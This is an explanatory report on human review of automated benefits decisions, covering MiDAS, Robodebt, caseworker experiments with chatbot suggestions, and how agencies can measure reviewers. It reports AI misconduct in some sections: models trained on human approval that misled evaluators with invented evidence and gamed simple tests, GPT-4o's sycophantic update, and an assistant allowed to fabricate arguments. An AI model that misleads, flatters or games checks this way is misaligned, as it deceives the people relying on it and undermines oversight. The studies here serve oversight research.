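American states now have a strong financial reason to find payment errors. From October 2027, federal law will make them pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits unless their payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, is below 6%. The national rate in fiscal 2024 was 10.93%, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026).

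One response is to have an experienced worker check cases before the state pays any money. Arizona already does this for cases that its data mark as high-risk, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*. In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used a simulation to compare three ways of directing these checks:

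- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks households by their chance of a payment error, and reviewers search chosen parts of each high-risk case, such as income or housing costs.
- **AI flags.** An LLM reads every case file and points to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip.
- **Both together.** Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have no flags.

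Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on audit records from 2022 and 2023 and ran the simulation on records from 2024. The simulation took errors that auditors had already found and assumed that AI would flag 80% of those visible in the documents; no LLM read any files. It also assumed that 80% of flags would be real errors, that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag, and that they would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. Without a flag, searching one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

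In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. AI flags alone worked quickly in California, but in Massachusetts there were no more errors they could catch before the state reached the target, because an LLM cannot flag income that is missing from the file.

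Much of the cost advantage comes from the assumptions about flags. If 80% of flags are real and 80% of those are corrected, a reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour fixes about 7.7 errors in that time. If only 30% of flags were real, the reviewer would fix about 2.9. Chohlas-Wood never varied the share of false flags separately, but did vary many other assumptions, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places. When ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, the typical cost ratio fell from about seven to 2.8.

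The figures also leave out the cost of building the AI tool, and the simulation did not measure delays, extra demands for documents or wrongful refusals. The simulation is a good reason to run a pilot, in which a state would compare the tool's flags with independent human checks and then measure how long its reviewers take. Even the simulation could compare methods only because SNAP audits a random sample of payments, since records of flagged cases alone could not have shown which errors the flags would miss.

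### Michigan: fraud findings that few people appealed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims and impose penalties. It sent suspects a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. A claimant who did not reply was found guilty of fraud by default, as the court explains in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*.

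The agency often averaged a person's wages over the 13 weeks of a quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of the quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, they appeared to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of the claim.

When the state later reviewed the fraud findings, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An earlier and better-known figure of 93% came from a review of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

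Staff had worked on another 22,589 cases that nobody appealed. Reviewers reversed 44% of those, so human involvement had left many errors in place. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in staff-handled cases to averaged wages. An investigator who accepted the averaging would reach the same wrong answer as the computer.

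Together, these percentages imply about 44,000 wrong fraud findings that nobody appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, so even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have exposed only about a tenth of the wrong findings, much as in the imaginary agency above. Poor notice was part of the reason so few people appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, which kept them from appealing in time.

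In the appeals that went ahead, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. That should have prompted a random audit of the other cases within weeks, even though the success rate among appellants is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. The full review ended in August 2017, two years after the automatic decisions stopped. By then, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Robodebt: rulings that did not stop the scheme

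Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the department took a person's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who could not explain the difference received a debt. Justice Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that compliance officers had previously reviewed such discrepancies and often sought more information from the recipient and the employer. The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

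Appeals did expose the fault in this case. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it kept averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. Kyrou, drawing on the Royal Commission into the scheme, counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging. The Canberra Times reports that about 114 others accepted it, though the commission found that these had not considered the relevant law.

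The department could have appealed any of the adverse rulings to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, but it never did. One internal recommendation in May 2018 advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The commission also found that nobody had told the department's secretary about the rulings. The official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

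An outside investigation did not stop the scheme either. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with recipients' experience of it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Averaging continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law.

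The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since asked all agencies to report tribunal outcomes, including settled cases, to senior executives every quarter and to set measurable targets for improvement. Most of the four agencies it examined had no agency-wide way of doing this.

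Kyrou expected new tribunal powers, including the power to make agencies attend hearings, to prevent a repeat, but there is some reason for doubt. In August 2024 the tribunal questioned another method of calculating debts, and in October the Department of Social Services announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law. A Federal Court judgment on Robodebt had already described the proper choice for a department that believes a tribunal is wrong, which is to heed the rulings or appeal so that a court can settle the question.

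Both systems were much simpler than an LLM. Their averaging made the same mistake in every similar case, and anyone who knew the rule could check it with a calculator. An LLM may treat two similar claims differently, so staff need more reports to see a pattern and must work harder to find its cause. A reliable process for turning reports into corrections is therefore more important with an LLM. Better software would not have solved the problem in Australia, where officials had a written explanation of the fault and still did not act on it.

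### A working procedure

If a tribunal finds that a home-care system ignored a claimant's need for help at night, the agency should restore her hours, but it also has to deal with the fault in the system. The deadlines below are suggestions, and an agency with few staff may need to adjust them.

1. Within one working day, someone sorts the report by the harm it could do and the number of people it could affect. A ruling that questions the method goes to the top of the list, even if the sum in dispute is small.
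2. The agency sets a deadline that matches the harm. It might allow two days to protect people who could lose care or income, ten to find the cause, and a month for a confusing letter.
3. One named official owns the fault until it is closed, and has the authority to change the system or order the vendor to. Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for over a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked.
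4. After the repair, the team reruns the case that failed, similar cases and the whole test set. It then audits a random sample of new decisions, because a repair that works on test cases may fail on live ones.
5. The agency searches its records for everyone whom the same fault may have affected, including people who never complained. It reopens their cases and tells them what went wrong, without making them apply.
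6. The owner records the outcome and replies to whoever reported the fault. If the agency decides to change nothing, a senior official signs the reasons.

The search in the fifth step depends on records the agency must start keeping before anything goes wrong. If the agency stores only final decisions, it cannot tell which claimants mentioned help at night or which version of the system assessed them, and may have to reopen every file.

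The agency should also write its rule for suspending the system before release, when nobody has a failure to defend. Suppose it tolerates serious errors in 1% of decisions and audits 300 cases a month. At that error rate, an audit would find about three serious errors on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. Eight is therefore a reasonable point at which to stop automatic decisions and return the work to staff. Some events should trigger suspension regardless of the number of errors, such as a ruling that the method is unlawful, unless the agency promptly appeals and protects claimants in the meantime. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, told Axios that a sharp fall in the number of people found eligible may be a sign of a faulty system, so such a fall should at least trigger an immediate audit.

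The rule for suspending a system must also cover restarting it. Robodebt's pause in 2017 dealt with recipients' experience of the scheme but left the income averaging in place. Before a suspended system resumes, someone outside the team that runs it should review the original complaints, the rulings and any legal advice, and confirm that the agency has fixed the fault that led to the suspension.

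## When evaluators cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

Override logs, audits and test scores all depend on someone noticing that an answer is wrong. If the caseworkers checking the answers don't know the rules, repeating the check every month won't give the agency better information.

### The caseworker experiment

The most direct evidence on how often this happens in benefits work comes from an experiment that Gosciak and colleagues ran between May and July 2025. They tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles-area nonprofits on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The caseworkers, who had about four years of experience on average, help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims.

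The questions came from a set of 770 that the researchers built from federal records of mistakes by state agencies, such as a deduction that staff had wrongly left out. GPT-4 drafted multiple-choice questions about the most common mistakes. Experts who had audited SNAP cases in two states then revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The questions are hard by design because they cover points that trained government staff had gotten wrong. The experiment used 89 of the questions, and each caseworker answered 45. A card beside each question described the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability and employment.

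The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions came from answers the researchers had collected beforehand from two OpenAI models. For each question, the experts had helped pick the most useful correct answer and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100% by choosing which of the two to show. The results are less likely to go out of date because they do not depend on how accurate any particular model was in 2025.

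| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions they saw | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | None | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Guessing would have earned 20% to 25%. The best chatbots raised the unaided score of 49% by 27 percentage points, and the average gain across all the chatbots was 21 points. Chen and colleagues report a 40% improvement for Nava's chatbot, which seems to come from this average, since 21 is a little over 40% of 49. Reading it as 40 percentage points would make the effect look about twice as large as it was.

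In every group, however, the caseworkers scored lower than the suggestions they saw. The gap was about six points with the worst chatbots and 22 with the best. Between the second group and the third, the suggestions improved by 11 points but the caseworkers improved by only three. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on hard questions, where caseworkers scored 65% even when they saw only correct suggestions, compared with 22% for those working without suggestions.

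The researchers attributed the plateau to a lack of trust. Inattention probably explains little of it. Although 37% of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely, those who passed scored 77% with the best chatbots, almost the same as everyone else.

### What wrong suggestions did

To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

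| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Gosciak and colleagues say that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 points overall and by about two-thirds on easy questions, though the averages they plot give 19.5 points and 60%. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the second effect is uncertain, but its direction is clear. It is the more worrying result because most of these caseworkers would have answered the easy questions correctly without the chatbot. Overall, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than if they had guessed.

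Wrong suggestions did even more damage when the answer depended on the client's circumstances. For instance, only clients who are over 60 or disabled can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. On the test's four questions of this type, about 33% of unaided answers were right, compared with about 7% of answers given after a wrong suggestion. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but much of benefits law consists of exceptions like these.

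The caseworkers had little idea how good their chatbot was. When the researchers asked them afterwards what share of its suggestions had been correct, they guessed 76% on average. The correlation between their guesses and the truth was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality. Their agreement earlier in the test was a better predictor. Some caseworkers tended to go along with the chatbot and others did not, largely regardless of whether it was right.

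Experience made little difference. Among caseworkers who saw suggestions, each extra year in the job was associated with a score about 0.4 points lower, an effect smaller than its margin of error. Caseworkers who thought highly of the chatbot scored better, even after the researchers controlled for its actual accuracy. Unaided caseworkers scored 49%, below even the worst chatbot, so those who followed the suggestions more often tended to gain, whether or not they had good reason to follow them. Chen and colleagues conclude that such tools help "particularly" newer staff, but the weak effect of experience gives that conclusion little support.

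### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Whether a human check makes the final answers more accurate depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy of the AI and the reviewer together is then:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The AI alone scores *a*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − a)c − af, so review raises accuracy only if:

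(1 − a)c > af

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer makes a right answer wrong. Rearranged, the condition is c/f > a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. At 98%, the ratio must exceed 49. A reviewer who catches half of the errors made by a 98% accurate system will lower its accuracy if they also change more than about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

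On the 35 questions above, caseworkers were right 18.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, so *c* is 0.185. They were right 72.9% of the time after a correct one, so *f* is 0.271. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the pair would score:

0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.185 ≈ 0.67

That is 23 points below the chatbot alone. With these values of *c* and *f*, review would help only if the chatbot were right less than about 41% of the time, and no agency should release a chatbot that inaccurate.

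The calculation assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the chatbot improves. This roughly matches the caseworkers' behavior, since their willingness to agree hardly changed with the chatbot's quality. The 35 questions were also harder than average, but the results for the full test support the same conclusion, with caseworkers scoring 22 points below the best chatbots.

Whether this counts against the chatbot depends on what the agency would do otherwise. Caseworkers on their own got 38% of these questions right, so 67% would be a large improvement, and a nonprofit whose staff now work from memory would have good reason to use the tool. But if an agency would otherwise rely on the AI alone, adding reviewers as a safeguard would make its answers to the public less accurate.

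In 1,000 cases where the AI was right in 900, these reviewers would correct about 18 errors and replace about 244 right answers with wrong ones. A manager reading the override log would see more than 260 changes, which would look like vigorous scrutiny even though about 93% of them had made a right answer wrong. Nobody could tell this from the log unless a specialist checked the changes.

Telling reviewers to trust the system more would lower both *c* and *f*, just as general suspicion raises both. If reviewers accepted everything, both would fall to zero and the pair would score 90%, but the reviewers would catch no errors, and the people affected by the 100 wrong answers would have no protection. To be useful as a check, a reviewer has to be more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, which requires some way of telling them apart.

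Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. An agency might accept some correct answers being changed to wrong ones if the errors its reviewers catch are much more serious, such as a wrongful refusal of food assistance. It should then multiply each side of the condition by the average harm of the errors on that side. With the figures above, an error the reviewer fixes would have to be about 13 times as harmful, on average, as one the reviewer introduces before review reduced total harm. That is possible for some decisions, but the agency would need to show it.

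### How the test differs from real review

Agencies should not use the values 0.185 and 0.271 in their own plans, because the caseworkers were taking a multiple-choice test and had agreed not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. In an office they could check the policy manual, call a colleague or ask the client another question. The suggestions also lacked the source quotations that Nava's real chatbot provides. A reviewer who can see the rule on the screen should catch more errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones, if they have time to read it.

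The test also required an answer to every question. A real reviewer who is unsure can pass the case to a specialist, and that option might have prevented many of the mistakes in the experiment. The caseworkers chose their own answers while seeing the chatbot's suggestion, so someone who ignored the chatbot altogether would have "spoiled" many of its right answers. In most offices, by contrast, the AI's draft stands unless somebody changes it. This probably lowers *f*, but it may also lower *c*, since approving a draft takes less effort than thinking about it.

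Other differences made the test easier than real work. The correct answer was always among the four or five options, whereas a chatbot can leave out an exception without giving the reader any hint that it exists. The caseworkers also did not have to write a good question for the chatbot. The test was harder in one way, because the experts had chosen the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, and a real system will make some errors that anyone would notice. The caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

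Some accuracy levels also had few participants, as few as five at 60% and at 87%, so the point where the plateau begins is approximate. The finding about perception is the most likely to carry over to other settings. If caseworkers cannot tell a chatbot that is right half the time from one that is always right, their opinion of a tool is very weak evidence of its quality.

### Trust without feedback

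It matters that the caseworkers never learned which of their answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI assistant. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

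In the second experiment, the 128 students never found out the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the assistant disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. The students had felt unsure about those questions. The third experiment was a stricter test because the assistant had to talk people out of the correct answer they were most confident about.

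| Third experiment, conversations only | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never saw the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. People learned to distrust the bad assistant only when they received feedback. Trust seems to have started high and fallen only after people saw evidence of error, so an agency should not assume that staff will be wary of a new, unproven tool.

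Knowledge offered some protection against false arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among participants without feedback, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it did not. But people who had resisted a false argument trusted the same assistant just as much afterwards. In the second experiment, participants followed the assistant that was always wrong even though they rated it as making more mistakes than the one that was always right.

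These participants were students and online recruits, and an assistant instructed to persuade is harder to resist than a benefits chatbot. Officials with a client's file in front of them might do better, but they would seldom get such prompt feedback. A caseworker who gives wrong advice about a deduction may never hear what happened to the claim, and a correction on appeal would be slow, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's median for an Australian benefits appeal is 16 weeks.

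### Automation bias and selective adherence among officials

What went wrong on the easy questions is usually called automation bias. The term can suggest that people defer to machines in particular, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

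That is only partly reassuring, because people can defer too much to both. Jones and colleagues did find a difference in their fourth experiment, where AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, and they wrote much shorter messages, so the comparison is weak evidence of how officials would treat a colleague who knows the law.

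Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in their second experiment, with 904 members of the public, for both human and algorithmic advice. They did not find it among the civil servants. They think the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. If they are right, the effect could return as memory of the scandal fades. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they changed a hypothetical client's age or gender, but they did not vary ethnicity.

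Selective adherence is a separate problem from ignorance. A reviewer may know the rule but apply it only when the AI's answer seems surprising. Suppose reviewers question 20% of refusals for one group of claimants and 5% for another, although the AI is wrong equally often about both. The agency cannot detect this difference from its overall override rate and will notice it only if it counts overrides by group.

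### Raters who reward what they cannot check

The same weakness affects the model during preference training, long before a public body buys it. A rater who cannot check a fact has to choose between answers on some other basis. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

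In the earlier maternity-pay example, 70 of 100 raters preferred a warm, confident answer that was wrong to a stiff one that was right. This could happen if 20 raters knew the rule and chose the right answer, while the other 80 judged by tone and split 70 to 10 for the wrong one. Hiring 10,000 raters of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely. The wrong answer wins in this case because the uninformed raters tend to share a preference. If they didn't, they would split evenly and the right answer would win 60–40. With a preference this strong, about 43 of every 100 raters would have to know the rule for the right answer to win.

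Wen and colleagues set out to show that this happens in practice. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters each, to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. People judged answers the models gave before and after preference training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct and could consult a passage of around 5,000 tokens. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program.

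After the models were trained, people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% afterward. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

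This is now much weaker evidence that preference training teaches models to mislead, although for a time it was the standard evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument for one of them. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. The model in training was given so little of each story that in about 86% to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer.

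Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the story task with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, in which roughly a third of the problems were missing part of their text. They still think that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens under normal conditions.

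The correction is useful to a public body because many raters of benefits answers lack the source text, as that faulty reward model did. They see a question and two replies, but not the regulations. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy considerably when both the model and the person or model scoring it have the source text. The rerun changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

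### The GPT-4o update

A better-documented failure occurred in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it had made the model too agreeable, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Developers call this fault sycophancy.

According to OpenAI, its tests before release had generally looked good. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version while others keep the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none formally reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks it used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released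 the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

An earlier statement from the company, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, to shape its models, and that in this update it focused too much on short-term feedback. A person who asks whether their business plan is good may press thumbs-up when the model says yes. If the plan fails, it does so months later, when nobody is collecting ratings on that conversation. This is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people successfully.

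The testers were in a quite different position from the Los Angeles caseworkers. Some of them had noticed that something was wrong, but they had only a vague impression and no criterion to record it under, while the numbers were favourable. A benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose 85% of users approve of a new version of its chatbot, but two experienced advisers say it seems too encouraging. The chatbot may be telling people they will qualify when they won't, and user approval doesn't show whether it is.

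This does not mean that a few experts should always be able to stop a release. Testers have hunches about many versions, and outsiders hear about the ones that proved right. But a hunch like this takes little work to investigate. Before deciding whether to release the new version, the agency could have specialists check 100 of its answers to eligibility questions for overconfidence, and do the same for the old version.

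### When experts and practitioners disagree

Consulting experts does not always produce a single right answer. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) studied 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore, who offer emotional support but are not clinicians. Each held a text conversation with an LLM playing a distressed client, while another AI tool suggested replies. Six mental health professionals then watched two recordings each, with one reviewer per conversation.

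Peer supporters and experts rated the simulated client on the same scales and disagreed on at least one rating in 11 of the 12 conversations. They agreed on whether the client seemed natural in only five conversations, fewer than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = −0.24). The peer supporters generally found the client more lifelike than the experts did. Several experts found it too polished and too easily comforted, which could mislead trainees about how real distress looks.

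The experts also often thought that supporters gave advice too early or assumed feelings the client had not expressed. In one conversation the client talked of wanting to "escape from all these", and the experts were concerned about moving to solutions before exploring this possible sign of risk. If the service had relied on the supporters to evaluate those conversations, it would probably have missed this.

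Sim and colleagues do not treat the experts' judgments as the correct answers. Peer support has its own aims, and a remark that a counsellor would avoid, such as a brief mention of one's own troubles, can be good practice for a peer. There were also only six experts, and no two of them reviewed the same conversation, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed with one another. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between taking part in a conversation and watching it.

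A benefits agency should give a specialist's view more weight on questions that the regulations answer, such as whether a client can deduct a bus fare, than on policy choices, such as whether a chatbot should express sympathy before it explains a refusal.

### Knowledge, time, information and authority

"The reviewers missed it" can describe at least four different failures, and an agency that confuses them will spend money on the wrong one.

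| What the evaluator lacks | Example | What it looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions about CalFresh deductions | Errors survive even when the reviewer has the whole file and plenty of time |
| Time | Evaluators with three minutes to check an answer about a long story | Reviewers catch the error when the same case reaches them on a quiet day |
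| Information | A reward model that scored arguments about stories it had never seen | Reviewers can say what they would need to check, but cannot get it |
| Authority | OpenAI's testers, whose doubts did not stop the release | Someone noticed and said so, and nothing changed |

These categories overlap. The Los Angeles caseworkers lacked information as well as knowledge, because they had agreed not to look anything up, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have found the right rule in a manual. The causes are easier to separate in the story task. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so ordinary readers could evidently do the task. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, but the evaluators had three minutes.

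An agency can find out whether its reviewers lack time, information or knowledge of the rules by changing one condition at a time. It needs a set of AI outputs that specialists have already marked, with plenty of errors among them. Reviewers check one batch under their usual conditions, a similar batch with twice as long for each case, and another with the source documents open beside the answer. If they catch a larger share of errors with extra time, the workload was at least part of the problem. If neither change helps, they probably do not know the rules well enough. The agency should also count the right answers that reviewers wrongly reject or change, because reviewers may catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious.

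This test will not detect a lack of authority, because reviewers may mark every case correctly in an exercise and still be unable to change anything at work. To detect that, someone has to trace a few real reports from the person who made them to the person who could have acted. Robodebt would have failed this check quickly, because tribunal members had explained the fault in writing and the department carried on.

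Of the four, a lack of knowledge is the hardest for reviewers to report. People usually know when they are short of time, cannot open a file or get no answer to their warnings, and they say so. A caseworker who has never heard of the exception for disabled clients does not know there is a gap to report.

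## Making up for missing expertise

An agency has to decide in advance who should judge which questions, and then test whether those people can judge them, because it cannot wait for reviewers to report gaps in their own knowledge.

### Matching evaluators to questions

A chatbot's answer about maternity pay needs several kinds of judgment. A benefits specialist can say whether it states the rule correctly, and a caseworker can say whether it is useful during an interview. Someone who has claimed recently can say whether she would have understood it and how much trouble it would have been to follow.

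People who have used a service are experts on parts of it, such as which letters are confusing and how long the phone queue is. But claiming a benefit does not teach them which deductions the law allows.

In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) asked 154 students and employees of Laval University to spend 30 minutes with a chatbot that explains car insurance contracts in Quebec. Participants rated almost 82% of its 3,759 answers positively and fewer than 3% negatively. However, some of the more knowledgeable participants reported that it had invented an exclusion in the standard contract, referred to a rare form that did not apply, and given two contradictory answers to one question. Participants who knew less about insurance were more satisfied than the others, but the two groups trusted the answers about equally. As with satisfaction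 scores for GOV.UK Chat, the ratings are better evidence of clarity than of accuracy, and the few comments from informed users were more useful for judging accuracy.

Specialists are expensive, and claimants should be paid for their time too. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to pay claimants who take part, cover their travel and child care, and ignore the payment when calculating their benefits. Otherwise, the payment could reduce those benefits.

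Matching raters to the criteria they can judge fails if the agency merges their scores. If 20 claimants and one specialist all rate an answer's "quality", the claimants' scores will outweigh the specialist's on the law. The agency should keep each group's scores separate, under the criterion that group can judge.

### Measuring the reviewers

Job titles and years of service are weak evidence that someone can spot errors, and in the Los Angeles caseworker experiment, experience made little difference. An agency can test this ability more directly by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary review queue. Specialists prepare the cases, giving some a wrong AI output and others a right one. The agency can then estimate each reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong outputs she corrects) and her false-override rate (the share of right outputs she changes to wrong ones). Those two rates,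 together with the AI's accuracy, determine whether her review makes the final answers better or worse.

Suppose a reviewer sees 80 planted cases over three months, 20 of them wrong. She catches 12 of the 20 errors, a catch rate of 60%, and wrongly overrides three of the 60 right outputs, a false-override rate of 5%. If those are her true rates, she would raise one system's accuracy from 90% to 91.5% but lower another's from 95% to about 93%.

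The margins are wide, though. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, and for her false-override rate from about 1% to 14%. If her true rates were at the worse end of both ranges, she would make even the weaker system worse. Measuring her catch rate to within 10 points would take about 92 planted errors, or more than a year at this pace. A whole team can be measured sooner, since ten reviewers who each see 20 different errors give a margin of about seven points for their average catch rate.

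The method takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a case, each reviewer would need more than 13 hours to get through 80 planted cases, and specialists have to write those cases.

They also have to make the errors hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers to see whether AI systems would find them. The first errors were so basic that the test couldn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the researchers removed the sentence explaining how the key measure was calculated. Similarly, a benefits specialist could take a correct answer about medical travel costs and delete the condition that the client must be over 60 or disabled. Past appeals and audits are another good source, because they exposed errors the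 system actually made.

Planted errors show what reviewers miss, but not how often reviewers raise false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) needed two methods to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers injected 90 mistakes to see how many the tool would find, then separately examined 316 suspected mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers to see how many were real. An agency can copy the second method by having a specialist recheck a sample of its reviewers' actual overrides.

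If software chooses which cases people see, the planted errors should go in before the software runs. If the software flags 70% of errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, the two together catch only 56%, but a test of the reviewers alone would show 80%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

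A catch rate also applies only to the system on which the agency measured it. A false positive in face recognition is a wrong finding that two photographs show the same person. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to spot them varied significantly between algorithms, even when the algorithms performed about equally well. An agency that changes its model should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate again, even if the new model is just as accurate.

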